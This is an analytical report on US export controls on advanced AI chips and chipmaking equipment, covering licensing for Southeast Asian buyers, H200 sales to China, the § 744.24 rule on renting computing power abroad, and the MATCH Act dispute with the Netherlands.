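The tiers and national caps no longer apply. Exporters instead need a licence for the D groups, as they did under the older rule, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS describes as countries with "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

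The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a BIS statement reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Companies used to dealing with BIS's licensing officials may find that officials elsewhere in government now make the important decisions.

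A buyer in France needs no licence for GB300s, but its supplier must find out who owns the buyer and whether it will serve Chinese customers on a large scale. If the buyer later wants to sell the chips, it must also check the new owner, destination and use.

Japan and India, like France, are in none of the listed groups, so buyers in all three countries are in the same legal position. For India, this is considerably better than the Diffusion Rule, which would have capped it at 790 million TPP. India could lose this advantage, though, because the Secretary could designate it without writing a new set of regulations.

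A buyer in Malaysia must wait for a licence. The supplier usually applies, but the Malaysian company has to provide information about its ownership, customers and plans for the chips. The requirement also covers transfers within the country, so one company in Kuala Lumpur would need a licence to sell its used AI chips to another. Even for a strong application, the delay matters when chips are scarce and a new generation comes out roughly every year.

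### An advantage for American cloud companies

The five-country requirement doesn't apply if the chips are going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. The supplier must file reports, which Stan says are monthly. Microsoft, for example, can import GB300s for a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, without a licence, but a Malaysian cloud company there would need one.

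The French company Mistral would need a licence to open a data centre in Singapore, though it needs none in France. The rule puts companies from friendly countries at a disadvantage against American competitors in a fast-growing market.

BIS can defend the distinction on security grounds. American prosecutors can reach an American parent company's assets and executives, and Microsoft would be foolish to risk its business by letting a few thousand chips disappear. BIS has had reason to worry about some local companies, such as Megaspeed, a Singapore firm that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China.

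Still, the location of a company's headquarters is a crude measure of whether it can be trusted. The exemption covers an American start-up with no compliance department but excludes a large Singaporean bank with an excellent one. BIS could have exempted any company that passed a security review, as the Diffusion Rule's validated end-user programmes did. Its choice of nationality as the test suggests that commercial policy had some influence, though the text doesn't prove this.

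In practice, the licensing rules make it easier for a Malaysian AI developer to rent chips from an American company than to own them or rent from a local firm. This increases US leverage over the developer, because the American company could cut off its access within minutes if relations with Washington worsened, whereas chips in the developer's own data centre would keep working.

### Selling to China

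Until recently, BIS presumed that it would deny applications to sell chips above the thresholds to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. BIS made the change on 15 January 2026 with a rule allowing case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

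Two existing products fall within those limits. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just under the ceiling, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second. Everything more powerful, including the GB300, remains under the presumption of denial. The H200 is still a big step up for Chinese buyers, with 6.7 times the TPP of the H20.

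To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to meet a long list of conditions set out in the Federal Register. The main ones are these:

- **Volume.** Total exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The rule counts in TPP, but for a single model this gives the same result as counting chips. If American customers have received a million H200s since the product's launch, China can have up to 500,000.
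- **American supply.** The exports must not delay any order from an American customer for advanced chips, or divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications before they leave the country. It may test a sample from each shipment.
- **Customer screening.** The Chinese buyer must have procedures to keep military and other prohibited users from getting access, including remote access. The exporter has to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries.

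The buyer also has to accept some security conditions, including limits on where it may send model weights trained on the chips.

The volume condition caps a model's exports to China at half its American sales, so a model with no American buyers cannot be exported there. This rules out the old practice of designing a reduced-performance chip for China. The supply condition looks harder to satisfy honestly, because advanced chips have been in short supply for years and an exporter would have to show that TSMC could not have used the same production lines for an American order.

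The case-by-case review route also covers only end users located in China or Macau. An application to ship H200s to Alibaba's data centre in Hangzhou can therefore get case-by-case review, while an application to ship the same chips to an Alibaba data centre in Singapore faces a presumption of denial.

The January rule contains no payment clause because the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia and AMD had agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15% of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China, but that arrangement faced both objections. In January 2026 the administration instead imposed a 25% tariff on imports of a narrow class of advanced chips, including the H200, and exempted chips for American data centres. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the relaxed licence review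 applies only to chips tested in and exported from the United States. A chip for China therefore has to enter the United States first, and the importer pays the tariff at the border.

On 19 November 2026, Republicans on the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential, giving the first detailed figures on approvals. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). If all the approved chips were H200s, their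 combined TPP would be about 14 billion, roughly 17 times that of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

Far fewer chips seem to have reached China than were approved. The records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" on 11 May, and in July the head of BIS told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Sales then picked up, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) cites $2.4 billion of revenue from the H200 and related chips in China in Nvidia's latest quarter. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, and its forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors there, according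 to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

### Arguments about the sales

Supporters of the sales think a Chinese developer using Nvidia chips is better for the United States than one using Huawei's. The money goes to an American company, which can spend it on research, and Chinese engineers keep writing software for Nvidia's system instead of improving Huawei's. This dependence also preserves US leverage, since Washington can only threaten to withhold chips that a company still wants to buy. The H200 is also well behind the chips American developers use.

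Supporters also say the licensing process has worked. BIS approved about one chip in four, and Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, quoted by Inquisitr, called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

Opponents reply that computing power is what Chinese developers lack most, and that the H200 is much better than anything Huawei can produce in large numbers. They also doubt that the buyers were properly screened. All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. Being on the list doesn't by itself bar a company from receiving a licence, and some of the buyers were added only after BIS had approved sales to them. More worryingly, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low"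 in every application, although the committee's chairman considers two of the companies named in Nvidia's applications to be fronts for smuggling.

Much of the disagreement is about whether H200s replace Huawei chips or add to them. The sales hold back a rival if Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei, but they only give China more computing power if Huawei can already sell every chip it makes. The 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD asked to sell suggest that demand far exceeds what Huawei can supply, which supports opponents of the sales, at least for now. China's behaviour supports the other side. The analyst Patrick Moorhead attributed the low sales to Beijing's refusal to authorise imports, and Beijing would have little reason to turn away useful chips unless it thought they would hurt its domestic industry.

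Another weakness of the leverage argument is that dependence on American chips is useful to Washington only if it is prepared to cut off the supply later. By then, the chips already delivered will have trained models, and they will keep working after the cutoff. If Washington finds it hard to refuse Nvidia's sales today, it may not find it easier when those sales are larger.

American policy on the sales remains unsettled. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 12 November that consensus was growing in Congress to limit chip exports to China (CNA, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). About a week later, after the committee published its figures, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further restrictions were needed (Broadband Breakfast, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026).

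## Renting computing power abroad

A Chinese AI company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in another country. It sends its data and code over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, where the chips do the calculations. It then downloads the result, which may be a finished model. Until November 2026, US law mostly allowed this because the chips stayed in Malaysia and belonged to somebody else.

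### The cloud exception

BIS created the exception in January 2009, when it issued an advisory opinion, a written reply on how its rules apply, concluding that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. It reaffirmed that view in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, BIS treated software in much the same way. A company could let foreigners use controlled software on its American server, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

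This did little harm while BIS had no special controls on AI chips. After October 2022, it allowed Chinese developers to rent thousands of the H100s they could not buy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026), Cassia King of the think tank IAPS told CNBC in August 2026 that such renting was legal as long as the Chinese company did not buy or own the hardware.

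*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经), lists three things that could still bring US penalties: renting export-controlled computing power while on a US blacklist, hiding the real customer behind a shell company or false documents, and smuggling the chips into China. Data-centre workers told the magazine that many Chinese developers had settled on training their models abroad and running them at home, since training needs more computing power.

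The practice became a political problem in the summer of 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained models on GB300s in Thailand to get around US controls. 财经 reported that by early August BIS enforcement officials were investigating Chinese use of overseas data centres.

In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access. The Senate had not acted on the bill when BIS issued the November rule, and BIS relied instead on its existing power over the chips.

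### § 744.24 step by step

The new section of the EAR, § 744.24, is an end-use control that requires a licence to ship or transfer chips for a certain kind of data centre. Some news reports wrongly described it as treating remote access as an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule narrows the cloud exception considerably but does not abolish it.

The section covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, wherever in the world they are located. Morrison Foerster notes that it leaves out high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

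A seller needs a licence if it knows, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

**The amount.** "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total.

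**Linked data centres.** Data centres count together towards that figure if a network joins them so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore cannot stay below it just by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings.

BIS classifies companies that rent chips, like those that buy them, by where their ultimate parent is headquartered, so ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese. The restriction also covers indirect access, so a Malaysian reseller cannot rent the chips and pass the capacity on to ByteDance.

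**Later changes of use.** The EAR treat a new use of chips within a country as an in-country transfer. If a data centre buys chips to serve local banks and signs a large Chinese customer two years later, the operator therefore needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export.

A company that builds American chips into a foreign-made system cannot claim the de minimis exemption if it knows about the prohibited use, however small the chips' share of the system's value.

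The section exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security.

**Existing services.** Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

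BIS will review applications case by case. For the most powerful chips, this makes renting easier to license than buying. An application to sell GB300s to Tencent in China faces a presumption of denial, while an application to install them in a Malaysian data centre that Tencent uses does not, provided the Malaysian operator owns them.

The section also applies in countries where chips otherwise need no licence. For example, Mistral would need US government permission to rent more than 200 of its GB300s in France to ByteDance.

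### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. The threshold also equals exactly 200 GB300s, which fit into three of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets. Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel has 69 times the threshold. Because BIS fixed the threshold in TPP, the number of chips a Chinese customer can rent without triggering the rule will fall with each new generation.

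Developers train leading models on clusters far larger than the threshold. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, about 21 times the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for economical training, used 2,048 H800s for its V3 model that year, still 2.7 times the threshold. The biggest American developers have since moved to clusters of 100,000 chips or more.

The threshold limits how fast a customer can compute but not its total computation, so a developer can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, and a cluster just under the threshold could do the same work in about five months. But running longer does not help much with the largest models. At 8-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second, and a cluster running at 40% of that peak would need more than five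 years to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's mark of 10^26 operations.

The threshold therefore looks too low if the only aim is to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models abroad. But BIS also wants to restrict running advanced models, and a few hundred modern chips can serve many users. A low threshold also makes evasion more tedious, because a customer has to split a large order into many small ones.

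### How much do Chinese companies rent?

There seems to be no reliable public total for computing power rented abroad, only reports of individual deals. *华为芯片接连突破，国产模型四处找货* (AI钦天监, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Tencent agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced chips from Oracle in several Southeast Asian data centres, for about $7 billion over five years. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200s in Malaysia with a company called Aolani Cloud.

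Nscale, a British company that rents out AI chips, has about $3 billion of leases with Chinese customers. One lease gives Tencent access to 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia (AIAIAI.FYI, *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms*, 2026, summarising another Financial Times report). ByteDance has also had access to more than 2,000 B200s at Nscale's data centre in Norway (Morales, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, 2026).

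| Customer and supplier | Location | Reported chips | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent, Oracle | Southeast Asia | About 100,000, model not named | About 130 if they match the H100 |
| ByteDance, Aolani Cloud | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s (planned) | About 108 |
| Tencent, Nscale | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 30 |
| ByteDance, Nscale | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s | At least 6 |

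These four deals cover about 144,000 chips. If they need the same capacity per chip as Mistral's site, about 2.9 kilowatts, they would use roughly 420 megawatts. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of data centres inside China at over 24 gigawatts, so the four deals would add less than 2%. That comparison understates the rentals' importance, because the Chinese figure covers data centres of every kind, and most of them probably contain no chips as good as a B200.

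Construction figures suggest the total could have grown quickly. Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to Caijing. In August 2026 the research firm DC Byte counted 31 planned data centres of at least 100 megawatts in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which had only two of that size. Neither figure shows what share Chinese customers would have used.

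### A Malaysian operator with two tenants

A hypothetical operator in Johor owns 2,000 GB300s. It rents 1,000 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer and 1,000 to a German carmaker, so each tenant has 60 million TPP.

Before 19 November 2026, the two tenants were in much the same legal position. The operator had bought the chips for itself, in a country for which BIS did not require licences, and BIS did not count renting them out as an export. The Chinese developer could train a model in Johor and download it to Beijing.

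The Chinese tenant rents 1,000 chips, five times the new rule's threshold of 200. The operator must get a licence by 17 February or cut the tenant back to 200. If it cuts the tenant back, it can rent the other 800 chips to the carmaker without asking BIS, because the cloud exception still covers European customers.

Suppose the operator gets its licence, keeps the Chinese tenant, and orders 500 more chips for the carmaker. It needs a licence to bring them into Malaysia anyway, but § 744.24 seems to apply to them as well, because BIS worded the control to cover chips destined for a data centre that serves Chinese companies on this scale, not only the chips those companies use. The carmaker's expansion could therefore be delayed because the data centre also serves the Chinese tenant. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves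 Chinese customers from the rest.

It is also unclear whether an operator must combine the computing power it rents to different Chinese tenants. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Two Chinese tenants with 150 chips each might therefore stay under the threshold or exceed it together, so a cautious operator would count their chips together.

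### Ways around the rule

A Chinese developer could rent 190 GB300s from each of ten unrelated operators, for a total of 1,900 chips, more than nine times the limit. Each operator would be under the limit and might not know about the other nine. The sites might count as linked data centres if the developer's software made them work as one, but an operator that sees only its own site would have trouble detecting this.

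Spreading chips across separate sites would work better for running models than for training them. Each site can answer its own users' questions independently, but training requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and ordinary connections between distant sites slow them down. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would also need about 108 sites, which would be expensive and fairly conspicuous.

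Hidden ownership is probably a bigger weakness. ByteDance rented its chips in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary called Spring, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer, according to Morales. Section 744.24 covers Spring because its ultimate parent is Chinese, and a supplier would be very unlikely to overlook the parent of a customer that large. It would be much harder to identify the Chinese parent of a new company with nominee shareholders, an office in Singapore and an order for 500 chips. Such a company would be breaking the law, but a supplier that had made honest enquiries could say that it did not know about the parent.

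The recommender exemption creates a similar problem. ByteDance and Alibaba run large recommender systems, and the chips that run them can also train a language model. A data-centre operator can measure how much electricity a customer uses, but it usually cannot see what the customer is computing. BIS could ask for contractual promises or audits, though a customer that wanted to cheat might satisfy both.

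The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there are not exported. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act could help close this gap by giving BIS authority over remote access as well as chips. A fellow at the Center for a New American Security told CNBC that BIS would still have to write a separate rule, and another expert told the network that an effective and enforceable one would be hard to write.

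### Were the earlier deployments legal?

In the November rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

Much of the dispute may depend on how broadly the word "for" is read. BIS describes § 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", under which exporters already needed a licence to ship advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. If the word is read broadly, a Malaysian operator that bought chips mainly to serve ByteDance should have had a licence all along. A narrow reading covers only chips that ByteDance or one of its subsidiaries buys or receives.

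The narrow reading seems stronger. BIS had maintained since 2009 that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, and companies invested billions of dollars on that understanding. The House would also have had less reason to pass a bill on remote access if existing law already covered it. BIS could answer that its opinions covered only the computing service, not the shipping of chips abroad to provide that service to a particular Chinese customer.

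This uncertainty makes it risky for an operator to apply for a licence before February, because it has to describe its Chinese business to an agency that may think the business was illegal. But if it doesn't apply, it has to drop the customer or risk losing its supply of chips.

### The first weeks

A week before the rule took effect, Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported that some Chinese companies were preparing for it by contacting overseas data centres to reserve capacity, and that one major Chinese cloud company had discussed doing so. Tencent told Reuters that its purchases and leases complied with the law, including export controls.

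Suppliers then went further than the rule required. According to press reports collected by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries that now need licences, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the article, counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The new licence requirement for those countries, rather than § 744.24, probably accounts for some of this.

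The law firm Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise with BIS before the comment period closes in January.

SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train models in China and run them abroad, the reverse of their earlier practice. That would exploit the rule's weak points, since a developer can split the work of answering users among small sites much more easily than a training run. But it would require many more advanced chips inside China, which developers would have to buy under licence, smuggle in or get from Huawei.

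## Chipmaking machines and contract chipmakers

Huawei can sell only as many AI chips as its factories and suppliers can make, and they still rely on foreign machines. A developer outside China that wants to stop buying from Nvidia can design its own chip, as Google and Amazon have done, but it then needs a foundry to make it. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make the most advanced chips, and all three equip their factories with American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

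Making a chip takes hundreds of steps. The factory lays a thin film on a silicon wafer (deposition), prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), removes the material the pattern leaves exposed (etching), inspects the result and repeats the cycle. Three California companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, lead in several of these steps. ASML dominates lithography, and Tokyo Electron of Japan is strong in deposition and etching.

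### American parts in Dutch and Japanese machines

ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands, but some of their parts and software come from the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer, in San Diego, makes the excimer lasers that produce the light for deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. These lasers wear out and need regular replacement. ASML also builds parts of its machines in Connecticut and develops software in Silicon Valley that corrects chip patterns before printing. Its most important German suppliers are Zeiss, which makes the optics, and Trumpf, which makes lasers for the extreme ultraviolet machines.

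Tokyo Electron's dependence on American technology is less visible. Etching and deposition machines typically need precise gas-flow controllers and radio-frequency power supplies, and American firms such as MKS and Advanced Energy are leading suppliers of both. The machines also contain control chips, which engineers nearly always design with American software. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, all the tools at issue, from ASML's lithography machines to Tokyo Electron's etchers, rely on some American technology. Under the rules described earlier, even a very small amount gives the United States a claim to jurisdiction.

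That claim is harder to use, because if Washington cut ASML off from Cymer's lasers altogether, ASML could not deliver machines to TSMC, Intel or Micron, and American AI companies would soon run short of chips. A narrower, more credible restriction would let Cymer keep supplying ASML as long as the lasers did not end up in machines for certain Chinese factories.

### How the Netherlands and Japan adopted controls

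The most advanced lithography machines were the easiest to keep out of China. The first Trump administration pressed the Dutch government not to let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine there, and ASML has never done so.

The older DUV machines matter too, because a factory can use them to make fairly advanced chips. The best of them, called immersion machines, put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer lines. The Chinese foundry SMIC has used these machines to make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei by printing a single chip layer in several passes.

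When BIS restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, the rules mainly hurt American companies. Lam Research expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion of revenue in 2023, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling many comparable machines. American toolmakers complained, and the Biden administration spent the following months persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt restrictions of their own. The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 but did not publish it.

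Japan added 23 kinds of equipment to its export control list from 23 July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring licences for the more advanced immersion lithography machines on 1 September. Neither measure named China, but both were widely understood to target it.

In October 2023 BIS used the zero de minimis limit to claim jurisdiction over shipments of two somewhat older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories. That limit did not apply if the exporting country had its own control. In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the same two models, a restriction that the United States wanted. This gave the Netherlands back control over licensing, and ASML announced that it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

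The December 2024 exemption for machines exported from Japan, the Netherlands and other listed countries offered a similar bargain. South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan were not on the list. The exemption depends on where a machine is exported from, so a Dutch company can lose it for machines it builds in an unlisted country. ASM International, a Dutch maker of deposition machines, has a large factory in Singapore. Its exports from there to China can fall under US law, even if the same machines would be exempt if shipped from the Netherlands.

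### Servicing machines already in China

The national controls deal mostly with new machines. Chinese factories already own many older ones, which need constant maintenance. The toolmakers keep full-time engineers at the factories to calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and update the software.

American rules forbid Applied Materials, Lam and KLA to service equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron do so, according to ChinaTalk, including on machines they could no longer sell. Servicing in China can bring in as much as 25% of a company's income, so the American firms have lost lucrative work to foreign competitors that were supposed to face equivalent rules.

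The effect of a servicing ban is uncertain. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk think the affected machines would be inoperable within a year. But most of the engineers who maintain them are Chinese locals who could keep doing the work for another employer. Parts are a harder problem, because a factory that can't get a new laser from Cymer or its Japanese competitor Gigaphoton would have to use a Chinese substitute or buy through unauthorised dealers. Chinese equipment may be good enough to fill the gap in etching and deposition, but probably not in lithography. A ban that covered engineers but not lasers would therefore do much less damage than one that covered both.

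### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress have tried to close these gaps with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the House bill on 2 April 2026 with five Republican and five Democratic cosponsors, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced a Senate version the same month.

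The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, combines two kinds of restriction. The first covers specified machines sent anywhere in China or another "country of concern", including every immersion DUV machine, however old, and in general any equipment that no such country makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The second covers particular factories. It would bar them from receiving almost any item that US law can restrict, and bar anyone from servicing such items there.

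The introduced bill named 15 Chinese companies in its statement of congressional opinion, which has no legal force. They were the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, as well as Huawei and ten equipment makers. The binding definition of a "covered facility" was broader. It included the four chipmakers, Huawei, every Chinese equipment maker, and anyone with a joint venture, joint research agreement or "similar type of arrangement" with one of them. STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian chipmaker, has Hua Hong manufacture some of its microcontrollers. Read literally, the definition could have covered STMicroelectronics' own factories in France and Italy. The bill's sponsors can hardly have intended this, but it helps explain why European companies were alarmed.

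Existing factories in China that belong to foreign companies, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, were exempt.

The timetable in the introduced text runs as follows:

- Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments list the machines and factories concerned. They also start negotiating with the allied governments immediately.
- By day 150, they either certify that every allied supplier country has adopted matching controls or tell Congress which have not.
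- They can extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps".
- If an ally still has not acted, they must extend US controls to its equipment. They can claim jurisdiction over the machines directly, restrict the use of essential American components, or do both.

The component option would turn the narrower threat against ASML into official policy, since BIS could allow Cymer's lasers for Taiwan and forbid them for SMIC. If an ally later adopted its own controls, BIS could lift the American ones, but it would have to reimpose them if the ally backed out.

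An allied government would find 150 days tight. Even though both were cooperating, Japan took almost six months after the understanding of January 2023 to bring its controls into force, and the Netherlands took just over seven. With the extension, they would have had about eight months. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026 with this timetable unchanged, the deadline would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August 2027 with the extension.

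### What Congress changed

Baumgartner offered a replacement text before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted. The version published by the U.S. House of Representatives no longer opened by calling equipment controls one of the country's most effective defences. The list of targets also seems to have become shorter. ChinaTalk's description of the bill after the vote names only SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and any Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. It omits the Chinese toolmakers and Hua Hong, which mostly makes older kinds of chip. The narrower version would leave ASML with more customers in China.

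The committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reports that senators planned in July to put it in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the measure, says the Senate text is stronger than the committee's.

The bill still looked unlikely to become law until the autumn, when new revelations about chip smuggling and the Singapore firm Megaspeed strengthened those in Congress who wanted tougher controls. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the chip bills.

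On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes the MATCH Act. The House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). In the same article, Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, said the new text was softer than the original but would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that China can now buy. Before the text was released, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had called the proposal too broad and thought it might slip to 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The release makes a delay look less likely, but neither chamber had passed the bill as of 9 December.

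### The sponsors' case and the Dutch objection

Supporters of the bill want to preserve the American and allied lead in advanced chips, and they think the United States has spent long enough negotiating with its allies. It adopted strict controls first and expected them to follow, but four years later ASML and Tokyo Electron are still servicing machines in factories that American companies can't enter. A law would also be harder to bargain away than a regulation. The Commerce Department can rewrite its rules overnight as part of a trade deal with Beijing, as it did with the affiliates rule, but repealing the MATCH Act would take a vote in Congress. ChinaTalk goes too far in describing the resulting controls as almost immutable, since the House text as introduced would expire after five years, and Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to have discretion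 over how aggressively to apply the law.

The Dutch government objects mainly to the US making the decision. In November 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that every country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, offered closer coordination "on an equal footing" and denied any leakage in Europe's controls (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). On 9 December the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington to lobby against the bill.

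ASML had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). China accounted for 27% of that, or about €8.8 billion, and the company expects China's share to fall to about 20% in 2026. The investment research firm Morningstar estimated that the bill threatened €5 billion to €7 billion of sales, or 15% to 21% of the 2025 total.

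A Dutch member of parliament probably exaggerated in calling the bill disastrous for ASML and the Dutch economy. Morningstar thought ASML could sell other customers most of the machines that China would have bought, because chipmakers everywhere are waiting for them. ASML could not replace its income from servicing machines in China this way, since those machines will stay there. But a company with a long order book can survive losing a fifth of its sales much more easily than one struggling to find buyers.

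ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the bill would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). The argument also serves ASML's interest in continuing to sell. China has been trying to replace foreign machines for years, and existing controls already give it a powerful reason to do so. Still, Dassen may be right about the older machines. A Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little commercial reason to try an inferior local machine, and a total ban would stop it from buying ASML's.

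CSIS raises a different concern, about memory chips. China's main memory producers, CXMT and YMTC, depend heavily on ASML equipment. Memory is already scarce because of demand from AI data centres, and prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. If the bill disabled the two companies' factories, the shortage would worsen for everyone, including American AI companies. Supporters could reply that the harm would be temporary, and that buying more memory from CXMT would create dependence on a Chinese supplier.

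Since 2023, the Netherlands and Japan have both used national powers to control chipmaking machines not covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement among 42 countries. The Dutch did so under an EU regulation that allows such measures for reasons of public security. This suggests that CSIS is wrong in its further claim that the two countries cannot control items outside the arrangement on their own. They could probably adopt much of what the MATCH Act demands, but the American deadline would make doing so politically difficult.

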